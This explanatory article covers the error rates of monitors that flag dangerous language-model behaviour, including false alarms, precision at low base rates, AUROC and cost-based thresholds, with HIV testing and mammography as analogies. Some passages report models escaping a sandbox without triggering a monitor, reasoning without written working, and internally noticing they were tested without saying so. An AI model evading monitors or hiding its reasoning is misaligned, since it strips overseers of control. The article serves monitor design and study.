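# Which error rates matter when internal features flag dangerous model behavior

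## Monitors that read a model's activations, and the errors they make

An activation monitor is a safety program that runs alongside a language model and reads the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. It raises a flag when those numbers resemble a pattern that its designers have linked to dangerous behavior, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. Most safety checks instead read the model's input or output text.

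Such a monitor can flag harmless work (a false alarm) or fail to flag dangerous work (a miss). For any given monitor, reducing one error generally increases the other, so the designers have to decide which to limit and how far. The decision is harder when dangerous behavior is rare. If only one conversation in ten thousand is dangerous, even a monitor with impressive test scores can produce flags that are almost all false.

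### From activations to a flag

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader. They trained a pair of models to translate activations into plain language. During an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the translations pointed to cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its text didn't mention it, so a monitor that read only the text would have had no evidence of this.

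The simplest way to turn activations into a warning is a probe, a small classifier that engineers train for one property. They collect examples of text, label each one dangerous or harmless, run them all through the model and record the activations. In a linear probe, training then finds one weight for each number in the activation. To score a new token, the probe multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

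score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. The arithmetic takes little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activation.

A monitor can also use features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions, chosen from many thousands. Each direction is a feature. Researchers don't label the features in advance; they look at the texts that activate a feature and often find a recognizable concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, obtained with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The model answered 129 two-choice questions without a mistake, but when the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features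 for "harm detection" that interacted with features for "refusal". When they reduced the strength of a single refusal feature, accuracy recovered to 93%. That feature therefore affected the model's answers, and a monitor could use the strength of such a feature as its score.

A probe gives one score per token. To turn these scores into flags, designers first choose the unit of alarm, which is what each alarm applies to: a token, a step in an agent's work, a conversation or a whole task. If the unit is a conversation, they combine its token scores, for example by taking the average or the highest. Then they set a threshold, and the monitor flags every conversation that scores above it. They normally choose the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of labeled examples kept out of training for this purpose. Some designers base the threshold on how harmful they consider each kind of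 error, while others fix one error rate and accept the other that results.

According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review. An automated safeguard might block a reply, pass the conversation to a slower and more accurate second check, or halt an agent mid-task. The harm from a false alarm varies greatly with the response. A second check uses some computing time, a human review takes up a person's attention, a block denies an innocent user the answer, and a halt can waste hours of an agent's work.

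The case for reading activations grew stronger during 2026 because the main alternative is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model check another by reading its actions and written reasoning, which works only as long as the model writes its reasoning down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In *Interpretability team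 priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that if more of a model's thinking never appears in its text, it becomes more urgent for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The accuracy of those monitors has to be measured separately, by counting their errors.

### What each error rate counts

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Each conversation falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is dangerous and whether the monitor flags it.

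| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor raises no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 95 true flags | 5 misses | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 9,999 false flags | 989,901 correct passes | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Confusion about error rates usually comes from losing track of the denominator. The *false positive rate*, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor fails to flag, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is one minus the miss rate. Each of these rates is calculated from only the harmless row or only the dangerous row, so none depends on how common dangerous cases are. A developer can measure them in a laboratory with a few thousand examples of each kind, and they will hold for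 real traffic if the examples resemble it.

*Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous, here 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. It is calculated down a column of the table, which combines both rows, so it depends on the prevalence, the share of all cases that are dangerous (here 0.01%). Precision matters to the person reviewing a flag, who needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly, here 10,094 in a million, or about 1%. At low prevalence it nearly equals the false positive rate, because almost all flags are false alarms.

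The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags in a batch of cases that are false, with the share counted as zero when the batch has no flags. For a batch as large as this one, the share hardly varies, so the false discovery rate is one minus precision, about 99.1%. In small batches, counting empty batches as zero can change the rate a great deal. If a monitor raises no flags on nine days out of ten and a single false flag on the tenth, and each day is a batch, its false discovery rate is 10% even though every flag it raises is false. Statisticians have procedures that keep the false discovery rate under a chosen limit, but anyone who relies on them needs to know what counts as a batch.

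The last rate is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false flag in a defined set of tests, called the family. Here the family is all one million conversations. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, writes the rate for a population of n innocent people as 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that the system flags any one of them. With 999,900 harmless conversations and q at 1%, the rate is so close to 1 that its first 4,300 decimal places are all nines. Reducing it to 5% would require a false positive rate of about one in 20 million. Corrections for the family-wise rate therefore make the threshold stricter as the family grows.

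Pollanen's own example is a surveillance system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes and flags everyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is one in 30 decillion, but about 0.02% of innocent people match at least 15 of the thousand, which produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

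The formula treats the cases as independent, but real conversations are not, since thousands of users may paste in the same template. Pollanen expects such dependence to raise the family-wise rate. That is right if the shared cause also makes each false alarm more likely. If the per-case rate stays fixed, clustering lowers the family-wise rate, because the false alarms occur together and more batches have none. At these volumes, this makes little practical difference.

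The undetected escape rate in the AISI study depends heavily on which runs are counted. The study had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the barrier without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the undetected escape rate was about 16%. The 45% is the better measure of how the monitor performs against a real attempt, because the 16% also depends on the model's willingness to try, which may change with the next model or instruction.

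### Why rare danger makes most flags false

The 0.9% in the example follows from a general formula. Let π be the prevalence, d the detection rate, f the false positive rate and N the number of conversations. The dangerous conversations number πN, and the monitor flags a share d of them, which gives πdN true flags. The harmless ones number (1 − π)N, and the monitor flags a share f of those, which gives (1 − π)fN false flags. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

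precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With π = 0.0001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the numerator is 0.000095 and the denominator is 0.010094, so the probability is 0.94%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a conversation is dangerous are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 95. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to roughly 1 to 105. Dangerous conversations are about 94 times as common among flagged conversations as in the original traffic, yet almost all flagged conversations are harmless.

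Half of the flags are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which means f = πd/(1 − π). In the example, this false positive rate is 0.0095%, or about one false alarm per 10,500 harmless conversations. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor has a good detection rate, half of its flags are true only once its false positive rate has fallen to about the prevalence. The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and lowers the false positive rate tenfold at each step.

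| False positive rate | False flags | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

The monitor in the bottom row would suit a review team, but it still has a 99.995% chance of raising at least one false flag in the million. If a single flag shuts down a whole system, even that monitor will almost certainly cause a needless shutdown.

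Raising a fixed monitor's threshold to cut false alarms also lets more dangerous cases through, so it is generous to assume that detection stays at 95%. If detection fell to 50% as the false positive rate dropped to 0.01%, only a third of the flags would be correct and the monitor would miss 50 dangerous conversations. Improving detection barely raises precision. A monitor that caught all 100 dangerous conversations at a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.99% instead of 0.94%.

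Prevalence affects precision far more. The same monitor, with the same threshold, would have a precision of 89% in traffic where 8% of conversations were dangerous. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence. The meaning of a probe's raw score also depends on prevalence. Suppose engineers train a probe on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, and a score of 0.9 on such data means a 90% chance of danger. In traffic with one dangerous conversation in ten thousand, the same score means a chance of about 0.09%.

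Stefan Axelsson made the argument for computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. An intrusion detector searches a huge volume of ordinary computer activity for a few attacks, and Axelsson concluded that its false-alarm rate is what limits its usefulness. Twenty-five years later, Pollanen still described highly accurate intrusion detectors as overwhelmed by false alarms at scale.

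A monitor with 0.9% precision can still be useful. It has narrowed a million conversations to about ten thousand and missed only five dangerous ones. That may be an excellent result if the next step is an automated second check. If a person instead spends ten minutes on each flag, the review takes nearly 1,700 hours and finds a dangerous conversation about once in every 106 flags. If the system blocks every flagged conversation, users in 9,999 harmless conversations get no answer.

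### What AUROC leaves out

Research papers often summarize a monitor's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Researchers can use the AUROC to compare probes before choosing a threshold.

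AUROC is convenient because it leaves out both the threshold and the prevalence. If the example monitor's ROC curve were two straight lines meeting at its one known point, its AUROC would be 0.97, but its precision would still be 0.9%.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can also detect very different shares of dangerous cases at low false positive rates. For example, monitor A could score 94% of dangerous cases above every harmless case, and score the other 6% no differently from harmless ones. Monitor B could score 94% of harmless cases below every dangerous case, and score the other 6% no differently from dangerous ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.97. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 94% of dangerous cases and B catches about 17%. At 0.01%, A still catches 94%, while B catches fewer than one in 500. B's AUROC is high because B catches every dangerous case once it flags 6% of harmless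 traffic, but few operators could tolerate that many false alarms. For rare dangers, the useful figure is therefore the detection rate at a stated and very low false positive rate.

### A benchmark scored at 8% prevalence

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from King's College London and several partner institutions, is one of the few evaluations of language model monitors that correct for prevalence. It contains 1,000 short records, written by GPT-5-mini, of an agent's actions in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Each ethical record is paired with an unethical one for the same task. In one unethical record, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they are preparation for choosing favored candidates in advance. The monitor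 is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict where they lead.

The main results use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On data that is half unethical, a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model in the test, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five domains. It presumably flagged everything or nearly everything, yet it scored higher than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.455.

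The researchers therefore used the formula above to recalculate precision for a prevalence of 8%. They give the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and clears 90% of benign ones. Among 100 queries, 8 of them malicious, it flags about 7 malicious and 9 benign queries, so only 44% of its flags are correct. The table shows the recalculated precision for five of the models alongside their F1 scores.

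| Monitor | F1 | Miss rate | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

Of the five models, Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 but the lowest precision. Its figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%, which matters little on balanced data, but when harmless cases outnumber unethical ones by more than eleven to one, most of its flags are false. *PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the five meets this standard when results are averaged across domains, but in academia alone GPT-5.4 does, with a miss rate of 22% and no false flags.

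All of these monitors are language models that read text. The benchmark also includes one activation monitor, a linear probe on the 22nd layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Its average F1 was 0.774, below Gemma3-27B's and well below the human annotators' 0.907. When the probe was given only the first 40% of the lead-up, its F1 dropped to between 0 and 0.11, depending on the domain. On balanced data, a score that low means it flagged almost none of the unethical cases. For a monitor that is supposed to act early, reports of the miss rate therefore also need to state how much of the task the monitor had been given.

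The 8% is a stand-in taken from studies of how often people send malicious queries to chatbots, which the researchers acknowledge differs from how often models misbehave. If misbehavior is much rarer, every precision figure in the table is too high, including GPT-5.4's 100%. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the harmless records, but the benchmark has at most 1,000 of those, so at 95% confidence its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. In the million conversations of the earlier example, that rate would produce about 3,000 false flags, against 69 true ones.

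## HIV testing: two programmes that control different errors

Blood services and clinics can use the same HIV tests, but their errors have different consequences. A blood service that accepts an infected donation may infect the patient who receives it, while a false alarm wastes a pint of good blood. A clinic that wrongly tells someone they have HIV may start them on drugs for life. Blood services therefore try to catch almost every infection and accept false alarms, while clinics limit the share of their HIV diagnoses that are wrong.

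The common laboratory tests give a reading on a continuous scale, so someone has to choose the level that counts as positive. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, report that manufacturers chose the thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, then left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people.

### What donor screening still misses

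A blood service can't count its misses directly, because a missed infection looks like a clean donation. It estimates the *residual risk* instead, the probability that a donation carries the virus and still passes every test. Most estimates rest on the window period, the days after infection when a donor's blood already carries the virus but the tests can't yet detect it. A study of donors in Benin, *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, gives the usual formula:

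residual risk = incidence × window period / 365

Incidence is the rate of new infections per donor per year. Researchers measure it by counting repeat donors who test negative at one donation and positive at the next, then dividing by the total years of follow-up. The Benin study used a window period of 22 days for HIV, a standard figure for services that test only for antibodies. Nucleic acid testing shortens the window because it detects the virus's genetic material, which appears in the blood earlier than antibodies.

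*Prevalence, incidence and residual risk of transfusion transmitted viruses* applies this method to Lithuanian donors from 2004 to 2018. The window periods in the table are inferred from the study's other figures.

| Year | New infections per 100,000 repeat donors per year | Implied window period | Residual risk per million donations, repeat donors | Residual risk per million donations, all donors |
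|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 235 | 21 days | 135 | 200 |
| 2008 | 35 | 16 days | 15 | 25 |
| 2012 | 39 | 4 days | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 2018 | 9 | 4 days | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The risk from repeat donors fell by a factor of about 134 between 2005 and 2018. The shorter window accounts for a factor of about 5. The remaining factor of about 25 came from a fall in new infections among donors, which is unrelated to the quality of the tests. Residual risk is the prevalence multiplied by the miss rate, so it rises and falls with the number of infected donors even if the tests stay the same. The comparable figure for the example monitor in the previous section is 5 missed conversations per million. If an operator published only that number, readers couldn't tell whether the monitor was good or dangerous conversations were rare that year.

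The formula also has gaps. Researchers can't observe new infections in people who have donated only once. In every year of the Lithuanian data, the estimate for first-time donors is three times the estimate for repeat donors, so the ratio looks assumed rather than measured. The window period is also only one way for infected blood to get through. An Israeli model, *Should Men who have sex with Men be allowed to donate blood*, adds donors who know they have HIV and whom the tests miss, false negatives after the window has closed, and infected donations that the laboratory detects but releases by mistake.

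A small study in Gabon suggests that these gaps can matter. *Genetic diversity of the human immunodeficiency virus of type 1* reports that 359 donors had no detectable antibodies, but a nucleic acid test found the virus in five of them, or 1.4%. The study estimated the residual risk at 648 per million donations, or 0.06%, which is less than a twentieth of that rate. Some of the five results may have been laboratory errors. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the low end of the study's confidence interval is 1%.

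### WHO's limit on false diagnoses

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) set precision as the main target for diagnosis. Countries should achieve a positive predictive value of at least 99%, so that over a large number of diagnoses, at most 1% are false (the false discovery rate). The number of people with a false diagnosis can still grow as the number of diagnoses grows. The target also doesn't limit missed infections, which WHO addresses separately by asking for tests with a sensitivity of at least 99%.

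A single test can't meet the target where HIV is uncommon. Suppose a clinic tests 10,000 people, of whom 1% have HIV. Each test detects every infection and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people (a specificity of 98%). The tests' errors are independent, and only people who test positive go on to the next test.

| Positive tests in a row | Infected people remaining | Uninfected people remaining | Precision |
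|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| Two | 100 | 4 | 96% |
| Three | 100 | 0.08 | 99.9% |

An infected person is 50 times as likely to test positive as an uninfected one, so each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 50. The odds start at 1 to 99 and exceed 1,200 to 1 after three positive results. WHO asks for a specificity of at least 99% in the second and third tests, but that would raise the precision after two tests to only 98%.

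The number of tests needed depends on prevalence. *The rationale for a 3-test HIV diagnostic algorithm* reports that WHO's 2015 guidelines recommended two positive tests where more than 5% of the people tested had HIV, and three elsewhere. As treatment spread, more people with HIV already knew their status and had no reason to take a test, so the share of positive results fell. WHO (2019) then encouraged countries with many infections to move to three tests.

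The relevant prevalence is the one among people taking the test. For Malawi, WHO's guidelines describe projections for 2025 in which 8.4% of adults have HIV but only 1.5% of those tested receive a positive diagnosis. At 1.5%, two tests give a precision of 97%. Malawi began moving to three tests, and an analysis led by its health ministry found that in selected facilities the change prevented at least 371 people from wrongly starting lifelong treatment in 2023. Three tests wouldn't be enough everywhere, because with the same accuracy and independent errors, precision drops below 99% again when fewer than about 8 in 10,000 of the people tested have HIV.

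The third test adds little to the cost. In the example, the clinic uses 10,000 first tests, 298 second tests and only 104 third tests. In a webinar on the guidelines, ICAP (2024), a global health center at Columbia University, explained that the first test mostly determines the cost of a programme because so few people need the others. Two-stage monitoring of a language model is attractive for the same reason, since an expensive second check has to run only on what a cheap first check flags.

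Requiring three positive results makes it easier to miss an infection. If each test has a sensitivity of 99% and the errors are independent, about 97 of every 100 infected people test positive three times. About one tests negative on the first test, and the clinic reports that person as HIV-negative. WHO therefore wants the most sensitive test first. The other two people test positive at first and then negative on a later test. In nearly every such case, the clinic calls the result inconclusive and asks the person to return in 14 days. Allowing inconclusive results lets WHO keep precision very high without reporting most doubtful cases as HIV-negative.

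### When tests make the same mistake

The 99.9% in the table holds only if the two tests make errors independently. If the second test gave false positives for exactly the same people as the first, precision would stay at 34%.

Even a small overlap in the tests' false positives limits precision. Suppose that 0.1% of uninfected people have something in their blood that triggers every HIV test, while all other false results are independent. About 10 of the 9,900 uninfected people then test positive every time. After three tests, the clinic diagnoses 100 infected people and 10 uninfected ones, a precision of 91%. More tests of the same sort will not raise it. To reach 99% at this prevalence, the clinic would need a shared false-positive rate no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

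WHO lists dengue, visceral leishmaniasis and human African trypanosomiasis among the infections that raise the rate of false reactions, and says that volunteers in vaccine trials can also test falsely positive. It tells countries to choose three different products that share as few false reactions as possible, and to test the combination before using it nationally. Each product's specificity alone doesn't show how often the products give false reactions for the same people.

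Swapped blood samples are another source of shared error, because even three excellent tests will then give each person the other's result. WHO therefore recommends that clinics repeat the whole sequence on a new sample before treatment starts, ideally at a different site and with test kits from a different batch.

A second test can add little, as estimates from the early 1990s show. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation for company employees, 0.3% of whom had HIV. After a positive screening test and a positive confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13%, so about six in seven of these employees were uninfected. Together the two tests multiplied the odds of infection by about 50, no more than one test in the table does alone. Two probes trained on similar examples could have the same problem, since if one wrongly flags a harmless text, the other may well flag it too.

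### A threshold from the cost of each error

Each of the two HIV programs is designed mainly to limit one kind of error. If designers can say how bad both kinds are, they can instead use that to calculate the threshold.

Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, given everything the monitor has measured. Let C_FP be the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a miss, each compared with the correct decision in the same case. For example, if a review takes ten minutes whether or not the flag is right, those ten minutes add to C_FP and reduce C_FN, because catching a dangerous case also requires a review.

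If the monitor raises a flag, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected loss is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the rule is to flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the monitor should flag cases that are at least 50% likely to be dangerous. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Only the least suspicious flagged cases will be near that threshold. The others are more likely to be dangerous, so precision across all flagged cases will be above 0.1%. Google later chose the threshold for a probe that detects cyber-misuse by weighting errors according to how bad they are.

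Doctors use the same rule when deciding whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B is the loss from a miss and H is the loss from a false alarm, so this is the formula above in another form.

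Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended the idea to cases where the doctor can order a test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, because elsewhere the result wouldn't change the decision.

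Suppose a missed disease is four times as bad as a needless treatment, so the treatment threshold is a 20% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. A test detects 90% of sick patients and gives a false positive in 10% of healthy ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9, so it can raise a patient to the threshold only if the odds were at least 1 to 36 before the test, or 2.7%. A negative result divides the odds by 9, so it can put a patient below the threshold only if the odds were under 9 to 4, or 69%. The doctor should therefore test patients whose probability of disease is between 2.7% and 69%. If the test is costly or risky, the range is narrower.

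An example from the National Academies falls outside such a range. A patient's probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat after either result, so the test would not affect the decision. Similarly, a second check on a flagged conversation is worth running only if some result would change how the conversation is handled.

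### Where to stop on the ROC curve

The cost rule requires an accurate probability, but many monitors give only a raw score. For those monitors, designers can use the ROC curve instead. The strictest thresholds are at its bottom left, where the monitor flags almost nothing. As the threshold falls, a typical curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its slope at any point is the gain in detection rate per unit increase in the false positive rate.

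Consider a slightly lower threshold that raises the detection rate by Δd and the false positive rate by Δf. With a prevalence of π, the change saves π × Δd × C_FN per case in misses and costs (1 − π) × Δf × C_FP per case in false alarms. It is worth making as long as it saves more than it costs. The best point on the curve is where the two amounts are equal:

slope = Δd/Δf = (1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN

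Swets and colleagues give the same formula and credit it to 1954 work on detecting electronic signals. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the prevalence is 1%, the best slope is about 0.1, far along the flat part of the curve, where the monitor flags freely. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the best slope is about 10, which calls for a strict threshold even though a miss is just as bad as before. Lower prevalence therefore calls for a stricter threshold unless misses are worse by enough to offset it.

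The slope also equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold, meaning how many times as common that score is among dangerous cases as among harmless ones. Multiplying the slope by the prior odds π/(1 − π) gives C_FP/C_FN, the odds at the cost-based probability threshold. When the prevalence changes, a threshold on an accurate probability can therefore stay at 0.1%, but a threshold on a raw score has to move.

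In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) argued that a threshold should suit the situation and purpose, and used HIV testing as an example. His later paper with Dawes and Monahan estimates that the number of infected people per 100,000 ranges from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range, yet the tests' thresholds stayed fixed. Thresholds also differed between manufacturers. One test flagged 95% of infected samples and 17% of uninfected ones, while another flagged 92% and 5%. The two tests were equally accurate overall, so they differed mainly in where each manufacturer had set the threshold.

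### Net benefit

The same cost ratio can show whether a monitor is worth using at all. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a method that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It calculates the *net benefit* of a test and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one:

net benefit = (detection rate × prevalence) − (false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w)

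Here w is the odds at the chosen probability threshold, which equals C_FP/C_FN. The formula multiplies the number of false positives by w and subtracts the result from the number of true positives. If a false negative is as bad as 1,000 false positives, then 1,000 false positives cancel one true positive.

The example monitor from the previous section checks a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and raises 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones. The table gives its net benefit, measured in true flags.

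| Policy | Net benefit if a miss equals 1,000 false alarms | Net benefit if a miss equals 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Use the monitor | 85 | −5 |
| Flag everything | −900 | −9,899 |

The break-even ratio is about 105. At a ratio of 1,000 the monitor is clearly worth using, although more than 99% of its flags are false. At 100 it does slightly more harm than good, and the operator should raise its threshold or switch it off. A decision curve plots this calculation over a range of probability thresholds, so people who disagree about the ratio can each find the result for their own.

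### The objection that the costs are unknown

The main objection to all these formulas is that they need numbers nobody has, namely the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which itself uses net benefit, describes both as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. People also disagree about them for good reasons. A miss in donor screening harms the patient who receives the infected blood, while a false diagnosis harms an uninfected person, and there is no agreed way to weigh one harm against the other.

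The usual reply is that designers still make the choice even if they refuse to say how harmful each error is. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* points out that a treatment threshold implies a ratio of harms. Swets and colleagues note that designers need only that ratio, not a separate value for each outcome.

We can work out the ratio from decisions people already make. Suppose a blood service discards every donation that is positive on one test of the kind in the earlier table. Among low-risk donors, with 30 infections per 100,000, a donation that tests positive has a 1.5% chance of being infected. Discarding it is reasonable only if a miss is at least 67 times as bad as a wasted donation. A clinic with a prevalence of 1% that follows WHO's strategy won't diagnose HIV after two positive tests, even though the probability of infection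 is then 96%. That is reasonable only if a false diagnosis is at least 25 times as bad as holding back a true one. Holding back a diagnosis usually means doing one more test. If it meant leaving an infection untreated, the second ratio would be hard to defend.

Working backward can also expose a threshold that nobody would have chosen on purpose. The HIV test that flagged 17% of uninfected samples had its threshold at a slope of 0.40. For low-risk donors, that slope is optimal only if a miss is as bad as about 8,300 false alarms. For high-risk donors, with 95 infections per 100,000, the figure is about 2,600 false alarms. Infected blood harms the recipient equally whichever group the donor belongs to, so using the same threshold for both groups means weighing the same harm very differently.

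This reply shows what weight each kind of error would need to justify a threshold, but not that anyone holds those weights or that the people affected would accept them. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who treat thresholds as a question about values in science, add that nobody can judge how strict a threshold should be without knowing the base rate. For a rare and changing danger, the base rate may be as uncertain as the weights.

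Still, a rough ratio is often enough to settle a decision. In the net benefit example, one person might consider a miss as bad as 200 false alarms and another as bad as 10,000, but both should prefer the monitor to no monitor. Ignoring one type of error altogether is riskier. Swets and colleagues describe buyers of cockpit warning systems who specified a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to supply such systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the alarms were seriously distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

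## Breast cancer screening: repeated false alarms and the counting of missed cases

Breast screening programs usually invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every one to three years for decades. If radiologists see something suspicious, the program recalls the woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy. Most recalled women don't have cancer. The HIV programs in the previous section control errors per donation or per diagnosis, but a woman may have ten or twenty mammograms, so a small false-alarm rate per screen can become a large risk per woman.

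### False alarms over ten years

Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) estimated this risk in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, using nearly three million mammograms of 903,495 American women. They counted an alarm as false if no cancer diagnosis followed within a year and before the next screen. The table gives a woman's chance of at least one false alarm of each kind in ten years. Tomosynthesis is a newer form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image.

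| Screening | Recall for more images | Advice to return early for another check | Advice to have a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, standard digital | 56.3% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| Every year, tomosynthesis | 49.6% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| Every two years, standard digital | 38.1% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Every two years, tomosynthesis | 35.7% | 10.3% | 6.6% |

The chance of a false recall on a single annual tomosynthesis screen was 6.8%. Ten independent screens at that rate would give a 51% chance of at least one false recall, very close to the ten-year estimate. That estimate is an average, and the chance varies widely with breast density. Among women in their forties screened annually with tomosynthesis, the ten-year chance was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. The estimates leave out a woman's first mammogram, after which radiologists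 recall about one woman in five.

Screening every two years instead of every year lowers a woman's cumulative risk of a false recall much more than switching to tomosynthesis does. Each screen is slightly more likely to cause a false recall on the two-year schedule, but there are half as many screens. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefits of the two schedules were similar for most women, although some women at high risk of advanced cancer may do better with annual screening.

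### Recall rates in the United States and the Netherlands

Programs can also recall fewer women per screen. The American figures in the next table are benchmarks published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* reports that the underlying data include 458,175 tomosynthesis screens from 2011 to 2018. The Dutch figures come from 32,980 women in a 2019 study by van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*.

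| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Precision of a recall | 7% | 27% |

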